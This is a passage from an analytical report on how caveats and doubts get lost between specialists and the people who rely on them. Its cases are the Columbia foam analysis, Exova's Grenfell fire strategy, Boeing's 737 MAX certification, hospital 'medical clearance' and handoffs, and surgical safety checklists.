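| Entry in the engineering support room's log at 8:59 | Apparently no safety-of-flight issue, but a good chance of tile repairs. |
| Official minutes of the meeting | Nothing about the foam strike. |

McCormack had told the meeting that the analysis was incomplete, so anyone there could have asked what was missing. Ham mostly asked him to confirm conclusions, such as that it would be "a turnaround issue only", meaning maintenance between flights. Schomburg then said he saw no safety issue. People listening by phone complained that they couldn't hear him, and Ham summarised his view for them. A flight director had already told the astronauts by email the evening before that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

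On 26 January, the team finished the sixth scenario, in which the foam had hit near the landing gear door, and again found no safety issue. Rocha pointed out to McCormack that two days earlier they had left Ham with the impression that all the work was complete. McCormack corrected this omission at the next meeting. By then Rocha was more comfortable with the conclusion. On 27 January, a manager asked him and several other engineers whether they agreed that there was no safety issue. They all said yes, although most of the structural engineers at Johnson still wanted pictures.

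Columbia meets all three conditions for a lost concern, though not for every doubt the engineers had. Rocha's emails and the team's briefing show that the concern existed before the accident. Ham heard about "a lot of uncertainty" and chose not to pursue it, so that doubt was not lost. But she did not hear that the official tool was being used on foam 400 times larger than any in its tests, or that the reassurance about RCC was extrapolated from ice.

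There is also unusually good evidence that someone relied on the verdict. On 29 January, William Readdy, who was in charge of space flight at NASA headquarters, discussed a Defense Department offer to take pictures. He accepted it, according to his own memorandum, only as a low-priority job because the Mission Management Team had concluded there was no safety issue, and nobody took the pictures.

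### Exova's missing analysis at Grenfell Tower

At Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, the specialist's caveat stayed in every version of the document, and nobody followed it up. The Tenant Management Organisation (TMO) that ran the tower refurbished it between 2012 and 2016, adding new cladding. On 14 June 2017, fire spread rapidly up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) attributes the speed of the fire primarily to the choice of cladding panels with polyethylene cores.

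Exova, a firm of fire engineers, had agreed to write a fire safety strategy for the refurbishment. The architects, Studio E, needed its advice to design a building that met the regulations. Under requirement B4 of those regulations, external walls must adequately resist the spread of fire.

Terence Ashton of Exova issued the first version of the strategy on 31 October 2012. He covered B4 in one sentence, giving his view that the work would have "no adverse effect" on external fire spread and adding that this "will be confirmed by an analysis in a future issue of this report". His description of the project left out the cladding. He repeated the sentence in the second and third versions, in October and November 2013. Exova never issued a fourth version or did the analysis.

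Bruce Sounes, the architect, understood from the sentence that it was too early for Exova to comment on the structure of the wall, but he also took it as confirmation that Exova had no immediate concern about the proposals. Ashton did not realise that Sounes had read it this way. The reading was natural, since people assume that an engineer who offers an opinion has looked at something first.

The Inquiry found that nobody at Exova had any information about the proposed cladding or had tried to analyse it, so the firm had no basis for even a provisional opinion. It thought Exova's statement of "no adverse effect", with confirmation to follow, was bound to make Studio E and the TMO confident that the wall would comply, unless Exova later withdrew it. Dr Lane, an expert witness, said that Exova could properly have written that it had no information about the cladding and would consider it later.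 That wording would have made clear that the architect needed to send the information, instead of implying that he could carry on.

### What the reviewer and building control saw

Dr Tony Pearson, who was junior to Ashton, reviewed the second version for Exova before it went out. He had seen floor plans with his colleagues' markings, but not the minutes of discussions with the council's building control department. He also had not seen Exova's draft strategy for the existing building, which he would normally have wanted for such a review. He did not know that the project included cladding, or that Ashton had never advised on cladding for a high-rise residential building. He had absolute faith in Ashton and assumed that Ashton would deal with B4 when he had more information.

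Ashton had asked Dr Barker, the colleague who reviewed the draft that Pearson hadn't seen, whether she was taking over the project, but she did not reply. She seems to have thought that he had taken responsibility for the draft, while he apparently thought that she had kept it, and neither of them finished it.

Pearson did raise one problem. He added a paragraph warning that residents would share an escape route with users of the non-residential areas, which official guidance did not endorse. He wrote that this was legal because the building already worked that way. Ashton had sent the document out without reading the paragraph, and it irritated him. He said he had already discussed the mixture of uses with building control, and he didn't want to draw attention to it in case they rejected it. In the third version, however, Ashton kept Pearson's warning and deleted the statement that the arrangement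 was legal.

Building control received all three versions. Ashton sent the first, and Studio E sent the second. The third was part of the formal application for approval in September 2014, ten months after Exova wrote it. Ashton met building control twice, and the Inquiry found no evidence that anyone discussed the cladding at either meeting. After the second version arrived, an official complained that the information was inadequate for consulting the fire authority, but he did not mention the missing analysis of the walls. The TMO also made the third version part of its contract with the main contractor.

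### Exova's defence

Ashton told the Inquiry that he could not comment on details he did not have. He had expected Studio E to send them and arrange a discussion. Exova had lost touch with the design team for months, and its appointment did not pass to the main contractor when that firm took over. Nobody asked him for a final version, and he did not think it was his place to tell the TMO that more work was necessary. He accepted that Exova should have pressed Studio E harder, but he denied that it had abdicated its responsibilities.

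The Inquiry did not accept this as an excuse. People had told Ashton about the cladding in emails and minutes. Less than five hours before Exova sent out the first version, Studio E had copied him into an email with a link to a report that named the proposed insulation and listed options for the cladding. He never read it, because the email was not addressed to him and nobody had specifically asked him to. The Inquiry also blamed Studio E for not asking Exova for a concluded opinion. Sounes had expected Ashton to ask for any information he needed.

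The external wall case only partly meets the test for a lost concern. Ashton knew the analysis was unfinished, and the architect relied on Exova's provisional view. But everyone who received the strategy could read the caveat that this view was still to be confirmed. They could not tell from the caveat that Exova had examined nothing, and would probably have assumed that the view rested on some preliminary work.

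A separate concern about the escape routes fits the test better. In August 2012, Cate Cooney of Exova told a colleague that the plans were "making an existing crap condition worse", because they added flats to a building where different uses already shared a single staircase. She saw a risk that building control would refuse approval. In September, she sent Ashton a more detailed and politer warning. Two days later, Ashton wrote a note for Studio E that did not mention a significant risk of refusal. Sounes said that the note and his discussions with Exova had given him some confidence, and that he had not known how concerned people at Exova were. However, Ashton said he had told the design team forcefully that the plans would not get approval as they stood, and Sounes accepted that Ashton might have done so.

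Better advice from Exova might not have prevented the disaster. The Inquiry says only that if Exova had pointed out the guidance on combustible insulation, others "might have thought twice about their choice". The cladding panels contributed more to the fire than the insulation did.

### Boeing and the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the first model of the aircraft in March 2017. Attention after the crashes centred on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

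In this case, the specialist was the manufacturer, Boeing. The FAA delegates part of its certification work to Boeing employees, who know the aircraft in far more detail than a regulator can. The Boeing vice president responsible for safety and compliance also led the unit that did this work.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also finds that the aircraft's chief project engineer at Boeing approved the MCAS software without fully understanding it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he had formal authority over the software, while the people who understood it had much of the real authority.

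Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the investigators' claim that Boeing withheld "crucial information" from the FAA, its customers and pilots on several critical occasions. They also concluded that Boeing had hidden the existence of MCAS from pilots. According to AirInsight (2020), an aviation analysis site, the investigators found that people inside Boeing had raised safety concerns about MCAS, and that the company had dismissed these concerns or handled them inadequately.

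If these findings are right, the case meets all three conditions. People at Boeing had concerns, the aircraft was certified anyway, and airlines and pilots relied on the certificate without knowing about those concerns. Managers overruled the concerns they dismissed, but those concerns were lost to people outside the company. However, "withheld" implies intent, unlike the innocent cuts in the cold-room example. A form with more space for caveats would have helped the clinic's directors, but it does little when a company prefers not to disclose its concerns.

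The investigators had about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. However, Democratic majority staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report, and Airline Weekly notes that Republicans on the Committee called it "partisan". Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The Committee replies that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in less than five months, something is wrong with the regulations. Both sides could be right, because a certificate can be accurate about compliance while passengers take it to mean that the aircraft is safe.

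### Where the specialist's knowledge ended

None of these cases exactly fits the description "reliance on one specialist", because a whole team produced the Columbia analysis, several people at Exova worked on the Grenfell strategy, and the FAA was relying on a company. Still, Schomburg and Ashton each had real expertise close to the subject in question, Schomburg in tiles and Ashton in fire safety. The people who relied on them did not notice that the RCC panels and the cladding were outside that expertise. Someone without any engineering knowledge could have found this out by asking Schomburg whether his advice covered RCC, or asking Ashton whether he had seen the design of the wall.

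In both cases, each side was also waiting for the other to speak. After the accident, shuttle managers said engineers with a safety concern had a duty to tell them. The engineers thought the need for pictures was obvious, and some feared ridicule if they pressed the point. The Board replied that managers had a corresponding duty, perhaps a greater one, to create ways for engineers to be heard. At Grenfell, Ashton was waiting for Studio E to send him details, while Sounes was waiting for Ashton to ask for them.

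### The trouble with starting from disasters

Inquiries that start from disasters don't reliably show how often a lost concern does harm. The Board had a similar problem with the foam. It knew of seven flights on which the same part of the tank had shed a piece, and five were Columbia's. The Board then found that cameras had photographed that part of the tank on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but only 14 of Discovery's 30, which cast doubt on what had seemed a pattern NASA should have noticed. NASA had missed two of the seven losses until the Board asked it to go through the old pictures.

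Accident inquiries record lost concerns mainly where something has already gone wrong. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 clearances and 400 of them lose a caveat on the way. Ten of the 1,000 end in an accident, including eight of the 400. Inquiries would find a lost caveat in 80% of the accidents, although 392 of the 400 lost caveats did no harm. In these invented figures, losing a caveat raises the risk of an accident from 0.33% to 2%. To work that out, investigators would also need the files of the 990 clearances that didn't end in an accident, and hardly anyone investigates those.

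Before Columbia's final flight, six shuttle flights had lost foam from that part of the tank, and all six returned. NASA's managers largely took these flights as evidence that foam was harmless, which shows how misleading it can be to judge clearances by their outcomes.

Hindsight also changes how people read the documents. If Columbia had landed with a few gouged tiles, Schomburg's email of 22 January would look like a sound forecast with a sensible caveat. After the accident, readers notice the words "loss of vehicle and crew". Cooney's email drew attention at the Grenfell hearings for its blunt language, including a remark that Exova could "massage" the proposal into something acceptable. The Inquiry accepted her explanation that she had meant changing the design, not tricking building control.

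In the last week of Columbia's flight, engineers at NASA's Langley and Johnson centres feared that damage near the landing gear would leave the shuttle with flat tyres. One of them, Bob Daugherty, arranged simulations and found that the crew could survive such a landing, though it would be very serious. He sent his favourable results to a wide audience and his worst ones to only a few people. Most recipients therefore did not see the full extent of his concern, but that concern was about the wrong danger. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, these engineers did not consider that the shuttle might break up during re-entry.

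Some of the criticisms would stand even if the tower had never caught fire and the wing had survived. Exova had no basis for an opinion on the cladding in October 2012. The Debris Assessment Team was using Crater on foam 400 times larger than anything it had been tested on. Anyone could have checked both facts at the time from existing documents.

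## What happens to open questions when patients are handed over?

Hospital teams hand patients over to each other every day, usually without harm, so researchers can study ordinary handoffs as well as those that went wrong. They have mostly counted lost facts, such as a drug dose or blood pressure reading. Much less research examines what happens to a doubt after a doctor has declared the patient "medically cleared".

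### What has to move with the patient

*Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (Kshatri, 2026) lists four things that have to move together when an emergency department sends someone to a ward: the patient, the information, the working diagnosis and the responsibility for reassessing it. It compares two handovers of the same patient. One is "admit under medicine for fever". The other describes fever with low blood pressure, names two suspected causes (sepsis from a urinary infection, or dengue), lists the treatment so far and the outstanding test results, and includes a request to reassess within an hour. The short version is true, but it gives a busy ward doctor no reason to come back in an hour.

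Treatment can make the gap worse. A patient with sepsis may arrive with dangerously low blood pressure, receive fluids and reach the ward with a normal reading. The ward nurse measures it correctly, but she will think the patient is stable unless someone has told her what the reading was before the fluids.

Kshatri describes *diagnostic momentum* as a label gaining acceptance as it moves through the health system, while the evidence for it is still incomplete. A patient labelled with "gastritis", for example, can turn out to be having a heart attack. Emergency doctors have to use provisional labels because they start treatment before the results are in. Kshatri thinks the problem arises when they don't tell the next team that the label is provisional. A doctor working alone can also cling to a first impression, but diagnostic momentum needs several people. If three notes in a file say "gastritis",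 a fourth doctor may count three opinions, even though two of the writers only copied the first.

Kshatri wrote these examples himself to illustrate the problem, and his review doesn't measure how often it happens. Counts of missing or wrong facts are easier to find. AHRQ PSNet's *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care* (2015) summarises a study of 200 hospital nurse handovers, in which nearly half of the patients' files lacked documentation and 23% of cases had a dosage discrepancy. Those failures are serious, but a wrong dose is a factual error that can occur without anyone having had a doubt about it.

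### What "medically cleared" covers

Psychiatric illness can cause confusion, paranoia or agitation, but so can an infection, a drug or a head injury. So before a psychiatric unit takes a patient from an American emergency department, it often asks the emergency doctors to "medically clear" them. Their checks vary between departments. Wilson, Nordstrom and colleagues (2017), in *American Association for Emergency Psychiatry Task Force on Medical Clearance*, found no randomised trial comparing ways of doing these checks. No specialty is responsible for ruling out physical causes of psychiatric symptoms, so the job falls to whichever general doctor or psychiatrist is there.

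"Medically cleared" can mean that the patient has no physical illness, that they have one but it isn't causing the behaviour, or that the psychiatric unit can manage whatever they have. It can also describe someone who needed treatment that morning. *Refining medical clearance protocol for patients with primary psychiatric complaints* (Casey, Guzman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 163 charts from a psychiatric crisis unit and found that 82 of the patients had received some intervention before clearance. A nurse who reads only "medically cleared" can't tell which patients those were.

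Doctors can also clear a patient of physical illness because they failed to find any. *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process*, an interview study, describes what happens when the first physical examinations don't explain the symptoms of a patient with a mental illness. Staff found it "easier" to assume that the mental illness was responsible, and one interviewee said that doctors in that position would probably refer the patient on. The psychiatric team is then told that there is no physical cause, although the examinations only failed to find one.

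The receiving team may also be less likely to discover that a clearance was wrong. Many free-standing psychiatric facilities lack the equipment and trained staff to treat physical illness, and some can take blood only at certain times on weekdays.

### How often do doctors miss an illness?

Tintinalli, Peacock and Wright (1994), in *Emergency Medical Evaluation of Psychiatric Patients*, found that 12 patients, or 4% of their sample, needed acute medical treatment within 24 hours of psychiatric admission. They judged that the emergency department's history and physical examination should have identified the condition in 83% of cases. Doctors had written "medically clear" in the charts of 80% of the patients whose illness they should have found. If both percentages refer to the same 12 people, doctors should have found the illness in ten of them and had written "medically clear" for eight of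 those ten.

Tintinalli and colleagues blamed most of these misses on incomplete histories and examinations. The misses were therefore mainly hazards nobody had noticed, not necessarily worries the doctors had suppressed, but "medically clear" hid how little the doctors had examined. Tintinalli and colleagues wanted a thorough discharge note to replace the phrase.

Other researchers disagree about how much a bedside examination can find. *Prospective evaluation of emergency department medical clearance* (Henneman and colleagues, 1994) studied 100 consecutive alert patients with new psychiatric symptoms, excluding those who were obviously intoxicated or had physical complaints. Wilson and colleagues report that 63 had a medical illness, and that the history and examination alone had suggested it in only 27 of them. Henneman's group therefore recommended extensive testing for such patients.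 But Janiak and Atteberry reviewed 502 charts of psychiatric patients who had received routine laboratory tests and found only one case in which a routine test would have changed the emergency department's treatment.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Henneman's patients had no psychiatric history, which makes a physical cause more likely, and a test can reveal a real illness without changing what an emergency doctor does that night. According to Wilson and colleagues, none of the studies they compared recorded what the physical and mental examinations included. Like the psychiatric nurse, readers of these studies know that someone examined the patient but not what the examination covered.

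### A statistic that lost its scope

The 80% figure from Tintinalli's study itself changed meaning when it was passed on. Wilson and colleagues cite it as showing that 80% of patients listed as "medically clear" had a disease that doctors should have identified. Tintinalli and colleagues actually found that 80% of the patients with a missed illness had been listed as "medically clear". The difference is large. Twelve patients were 4% of the sample, so there were about 300 in all. Even if only half of their charts had said "medically clear", eight patients with a missed illness would be about 5% of that half.

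The first part of the same task force's report, *American Association for Emergency Psychiatry Task Force on Medical Clearance of Adults*, states Tintinalli's finding correctly. But it then lists the finding alongside studies of how many psychiatric patients have a physical illness, and concludes that the rate "ranges from 19 to 80%". None of the other studies it lists goes above 75%, so the 80% seems to come from Tintinalli's figure, which measured something else. Pelc, Chandler and Rose (2026) repeat the range in *Limits to the "Medical Clearance" of Patients Presenting With Psychiatric Changes*.

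The task force and Pelc and colleagues both warn that the range is unreliable because the underlying studies have weaknesses such as selection bias and doubtful diagnoses. A careful reader would doubt the 80% but would still think it was an estimate of how many psychiatric patients are physically ill.

### A patient whose doctors stopped looking

Pelc and colleagues describe a single case. A 54-year-old woman with schizoaffective disorder and Parkinson's disease came to an emergency department after a week of weakness, falls and paranoia. Doctors suspected a physical cause and admitted her to a general medical ward. Her blood sodium there was 153 mmol/L, above the normal upper limit of about 145. The team attributed this to her drinking too little while she moved between departments, and fluids corrected it. They found no new illness, declared her "medically cleared" and called in the psychiatrists.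 The psychiatrists suggested changes to her treatment but thought the cause of her decline was unclear.

She went home after five days and returned a day later, having fallen three more times. The tests again showed nothing. The doctors now concluded that her psychiatric illness was probably getting worse. The medical team stopped ordering new tests, and she moved to the psychiatric unit.

Three days later, nurses noticed that she had trouble swallowing, and a speech-language pathologist changed her diet. On the tenth day, the nurses reported that she was eating and drinking less, responding less and speaking unintelligibly. The psychiatrists asked the medical team to see her, but within hours her blood pressure had dropped, and her sodium was 172. In intensive care, doctors diagnosed pneumonia, a lung abscess and diabetes insipidus, a disorder in which the body loses too much water. She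 died after about three months in hospital, and nobody found one diagnosis that explained everything.

Pelc and colleagues think the staff saw the patient's signs of decline but didn't read them as physical illness, because she had already been through medical clearance. They argue that her earlier high sodium should have prompted someone to watch for a recurrence. They wonder whether doing so might have avoided intensive care and allowed a more peaceful death, though they don't claim it would have saved her.

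Of the hospital evidence here, this case comes closest to a clearance that hid a doubt. Two medical admissions had failed to find a cause, which is different from ruling one out, and the psychiatrists had called the cause unclear. But this was one hospital, and the psychiatrists had been involved since the first admission, so they didn't lack the information the way Columbia's managers lacked the facts about Crater. If Pelc and colleagues are right, the clearance changed how the staff interpreted new signs, including signs that appeared after it. They inferred this, introducing it with "the thinking seems to have been", and they wrote it knowing how the case ended.

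### Replacing the phrase with a note

Wilson and colleagues recommend dropping the term "medical clearance" and sending a transfer note instead. In the note, the emergency doctor states that the patient is medically stable and suitable for a psychiatric setting. This means that a physical condition is unlikely to be causing the behaviour and that the receiving facility can provide any medical treatment the patient still needs. The doctor also sets out the assessment, its results, the reasoning and any further care needed. Pelc and colleagues add that "stable" describes a patient at one moment, so the next team has a reason to keep looking.

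This is close to attaching the engineer's email to the bracket form. It may help, but the task force describes its recommendations as preliminary and based on expert consensus. A hurried clerk can also still reduce a transfer note to "stable" or "cleared".

A clearance can also be short and still have a visible scope. Shah and colleagues, whose work the task force reviewed, looked back at 485 charts of psychiatric patients whom doctors had assessed with five questions:

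- Are the vital signs stable?
- Does the patient have a psychiatric history?
- Is the patient alert and fully oriented?
- Is there no evidence of an acute medical problem?
- Is the patient free of visual hallucinations?

Patients with five yes answers went to a psychiatric facility without more tests. Six of them (1.2%) had to return for further medical assessment, and none needed admission to a medical or surgical ward. The receiving psychiatrist can at least see what the doctor asked. The fourth question is the weak one because a doctor with a vague worry but no firm evidence can honestly answer yes. The task force notes that no simple tool of this kind has yet been widely adopted or been shown to work across emergency departments.

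The task force also says psychiatric staff can ask too much of emergency doctors. For example, it considers it unreasonable to insist on ruling out lupus in a 20-year-old man with low energy and a rash. If receiving teams treated every conceivable illness as an open concern, patients would be kept waiting in emergency departments, where beds are already short.

"Cleared for surgery" can also hide the limits of a specialist's approval. Suppose a cardiologist examines a man before a hip operation and writes that his heart is fit for an hour under a spinal anaesthetic, provided his chest pain doesn't return. The surgical list is marked "cardiology: cleared", which omits the operation, the anaesthetic, the date and the condition. Three months later, the surgeon plans a longer operation under general anaesthetic. The man has had chest pain twice since the examination but assumes the cardiologist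 dealt with it. Someone might still catch the mismatch in the operating theatre, perhaps while reading out a surgical checklist, but only by asking about something already marked as cleared.

### Results that arrive after the patient has left

A doctor orders a test to answer a question, so a pending test is an open concern with an expected date for its answer. The result may arrive after that doctor has gone home and the patient has moved to another floor. Kshatri calls such results "orphaned" if nobody has taken responsibility for them.

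He suggests that the handover state what is pending, why it matters and who should act. He expands "CT abdomen pending" by adding that the scan is meant to exclude an infected, obstructed kidney, and that a urologist must be told if the kidney looks swollen or blocked. A ward doctor who had only the short version could read a report of mild swelling and file it, because the note didn't connect the swelling to the fever.

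Wilson and colleagues allow a psychiatric patient to be transferred before routine results are back, as long as there is an agreed way to communicate them to the receiving doctor. This is a sensible concession to crowding, but the psychiatric unit can then hear that a patient is "cleared" before it receives the results. The doctor who cleared the patient knows that results are missing, but someone has to tell the psychiatrist.

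### The five parts of I-PASS

The best-known attempt to standardise handoffs is I-PASS, a programme based on a mnemonic for five elements. The table takes the elements from *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* and applies them, with invented wording, to a patient with fever like the one in Kshatri's example.

| Element | What the outgoing doctor might say | What it does for an open concern |
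| --- | --- | --- |
| Illness severity | "She's unstable." | Tells the next doctor to watch her closely, but not what the worry is |
| Patient summary | "Fever since Monday, low blood pressure on arrival, antibiotics and fluids given. Probably a urinary infection." | Mostly carries facts. The doubt survives only in "probably" |
| Action list | "Check the blood cultures at eight tonight." | Keeps unfinished work visible and gives it a time |
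| Situation awareness and contingency planning | "It could still be dengue. If her blood pressure falls again, call intensive care." | States the doubt and what would make it urgent |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the plan in her own words. | Lets the outgoing doctor hear whether the doubt got across |

Contingency planning helps most with an open concern, because the outgoing doctor has to imagine being wrong. For the bracket, it would have produced a note like "if anyone wants to hang a motor here, check vibration first", which the pump team could have followed without knowing any fatigue theory. The action list helps with concerns that somebody can settle by doing a task, such as the worn door seal, but less with a vague suspicion that the diagnosis is wrong.

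The receiver's synthesis checks only whether she has understood what the outgoing doctor said. If he says "medically cleared" and she repeats it, the handoff passes this check even though it omits the doubt. The synthesis also gives her a chance to ask "cleared of what?", but she has to think of the question herself.

### Does I-PASS reduce harm?

The main evidence comes from Starmer and colleagues, who introduced I-PASS in nine training programmes for hospital doctors in the United States and Canada. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events, meaning avoidable injuries caused by medical care, fell by 30%.

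These figures compare the same programmes before and after the change, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed. Doctors might have grown more experienced, or become more careful because they knew that someone was counting errors. With nine programmes, one hospital's local circumstances are unlikely to explain the whole result, but a trend that affected all of them could explain part of it. The programmes also adopted other measures along with the mnemonic, so the 23% can't be attributed to any one of the five elements. Some of the avoided errors may have begun with a lost doubt, but the total for "medical errors" doesn't separate those from others, such as forgotten doses.

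Later studies suggest that I-PASS improves handoffs more reliably than it improves patients' health. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) analysed 705 electronic handoffs in a multicentre programme. Eighteen months after I-PASS was introduced, eight of nine measures of handoff quality had improved notably, but the researchers found no significant difference in readmissions or in complications such as urinary infections and blood clots. Such complications may be too rare for a study of this size to show a modest benefit, and many have little to do with what one doctor tells another.

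Keeping the programme going is also difficult. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* names compliance as the most evident limitation, and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, a 2025 report on hospital physicians, notes that the benefits are clear for doctors in training, but calls for more study of whether the programme can be sustained among more experienced doctors and in other settings.

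Recent work on other formats also measures how well facts are passed on. *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department* (2025) tested a structured format for ambulance and helicopter crews who bring in children. Physicians' average score for remembering key information fifteen minutes after a handover rose 16%, from 7.60 before the change to 8.85 at the end of the trial. Physicians and nurses who received more key information also tended to remember more. But the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Clinical Handover Literature Review* lists information overload and overly long handovers among the risks, alongside relying on speech alone. A doubt raised near the end of a long handover could easily be missed.

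Much of the newest I-PASS research is small and measures whether staff use the format. In 2026, *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality* reported that the use of structured tools at a teaching hospital had risen from 0% to 100%, based on thirteen responses. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, a 2026 audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, found improvement in every element. Its discussion credits I-PASS with reducing "adverse events by 30%", although the original finding covered only preventable adverse events.

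## Do surgical checklists bring concerns out or cover them up?

The man with the hip operation, whose cardiologist never heard about his latest chest pain, still has one safeguard left. Before the surgeon cuts, the team will probably stop and go through a checklist. The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008, and hospitals in more than a hundred countries have adopted some version of it. The team goes through its 19 items aloud, at three pauses:

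- *Sign in*, before the anaesthetic. At least a nurse and the anaesthetist confirm who the patient is, what the operation is and that the patient has consented. They also check for allergies, breathing problems and likely blood loss.
- *Time out*, before the first incision. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, confirms the patient and operation again, and discusses what might go wrong. They also check the antibiotics and scans.
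- *Sign out*, before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms the name of the operation, the count of needles and sponges, and the labels on any specimens. The surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist then go over their main concerns for the patient's recovery.

Most items on a surgical checklist are facts for the team to confirm, but a few are prompts for someone to raise concerns. At the time out, for example, the surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps, the anaesthetist reviews concerns specific to the patient, and the nurses add their own.

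### What a tick records

One factual item is whether the patient has had preventive antibiotics within the 60 minutes before the incision, or doesn't need them. A tick doesn't record which of these is true, or the drug, dose or time. Suppose a nurse gives the antibiotic at 8:10 and the team ticks the item at 9:05, expecting to start at once. A missing instrument then delays the incision until 9:25, which is 75 minutes after the dose. The tick is now wrong, but anyone who doubts it can compare the drug chart with the start time.

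The anaesthetist's item is harder to check. In the hip case, she might mention the new chest pain and the limits on the cardiologist's clearance. A tick next to "anaesthetist's concerns reviewed" would look the same in all of these situations:

- She had no concerns and said so.
- She described the chest pain, and a call to the cardiologist settled the matter.
- She described it, and the surgeon went ahead anyway.
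- The surgeon asked "no concerns, anyone?" while she was adjusting a drip, and nobody answered.
- The team never got to this item.

In the third case, the surgeon has overruled an open concern. In the last two, she may still have one that nobody has heard. Someone reading the form later would probably assume that she had no concerns. They could check a tick for a drug against the drug chart, but they could check this one only if somebody wrote down what she said.

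### Eight hospitals, before and after

The best-known evidence for the checklist comes from Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*. They followed 3,733 patients before eight hospitals introduced the checklist and another 3,955 afterward. Four of the hospitals were in high-income countries and four in poorer ones. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%.

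The researchers also recorded whether teams carried out six safety steps, including giving antibiotics on time, confirming the patient's identity aloud and counting sponges. The table shows the percentage of patients at each hospital for whom these steps were done before and after the checklist was introduced.

| Hospital | Antibiotics on time | All six steps | Any major complication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
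| 1 (high-income) | 98.1 → 96.9 | 94.1 → 94.2 | 11.6 → 7.0 |
| 2 (high-income) | 56.9 → 76.9 | 3.6 → 55.3 | 7.8 → 6.3 |
| 3 (high-income) | 83.8 → 87.7 | 30.8 → 51.0 | 13.5 → 9.7 |
| 4 (high-income) | 80.0 → 81.8 | 67.1 → 63.7 | 7.5 → 5.5 |
| 5 (lower-income) | 29.8 → 96.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 21.4 → 5.5 |
| 6 (lower-income) | 25.4 → 50.6 | 1.4 → 18.1 | 10.1 → 9.7 |
| 7 (lower-income) | 42.5 → 91.7 | 46.7 → 92.1 | 12.4 → 8.0 |
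| 8 (lower-income) | 18.2 → 77.6 | 0.0 → 51.7 | 6.1 → 3.6 |

Hospital 5 had the largest fall in complications, although its teams never carried out all six steps on the same patient. They did start giving antibiotics on time, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, which looks like a success for a factual checklist item.

Hospital 1's results are harder to explain, because its teams were already carrying out nearly all of the measured steps, yet complications fell by 40%. The checklist's team briefings may have brought problems to light, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal briefings before the study. But something unrelated to the checklist may also have changed at that hospital. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams held the briefings, which were the part of the checklist meant to bring out open concerns, so the study can't show whether they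 caused the improvement.

Along with the checklist, the hospitals got site visits and help with training from the researchers, who also told each local leader where the hospital was falling short. Three hospitals switched from giving antibiotics on the ward to giving them in the operating room.

### Results from Ontario and from randomised trials

Ontario later required its hospitals to use checklists and to publish how often they did. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues compared patients treated before and after the hospitals introduced checklists, and found no significant fall in deaths.

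In 2015, Haugen and colleagues reported fewer complications with the checklist in a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups start using the checklist one after another, in random order, until all of them have it. If patients are getting healthier or staff more careful for some other reason, this should also show up in the groups that are still waiting. A plain before-and-after study lacks this comparison.

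The wider evidence is also mixed. In *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, De Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016) reviewed 25 studies of patient outcomes, only two of which were randomised, and found that adverse events after surgery did not improve consistently.

### How a form can show full completion

The British National Health Service requires hospitals to use the checklist, and hospital records show that they nearly always do. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports observations of 294 operations at five UK hospitals. Teams attempted a time out in 87% of operations but a sign out in only 9%. They communicated all the required information in 55% of attempted time outs, or 48% of all operations. One hospital attempted a time out in every operation, while another did so in only 42%.

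Studies elsewhere found similar gaps:

- In Colorado, hospitals described the checklist as standard practice, but Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, found otherwise after collecting 854 observations from ten of them.
- Salgado, Barber and Danic used audio recordings and found that teams carried out the checklist precisely 73.6% of the time, compared with an earlier reported rate of 97.6%.
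- Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found that staff at a children's hospital often skipped individual items, and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist.

Some of the gap depends on what people count. If a team carries out each of the 19 items 95% of the time, and omissions are independent, it will complete the whole list in 38% of operations (0.95¹⁹). Its hospital could truthfully report that it used the checklist in every operation, that it carried out 95% of items, or that it completed 38% of checklists.

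But staff also tick boxes for things that haven't happened. Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, watched 51 operations at a large teaching hospital in Ontario and interviewed nurses there. The hospital reported its checklist use from a separate electronic form, which a nurse in the operating room filled in, often ticking every box before the operation began. Nurses said "we never do debriefs", the conversations at the end of an operation, but the debrief boxes were always ticked.

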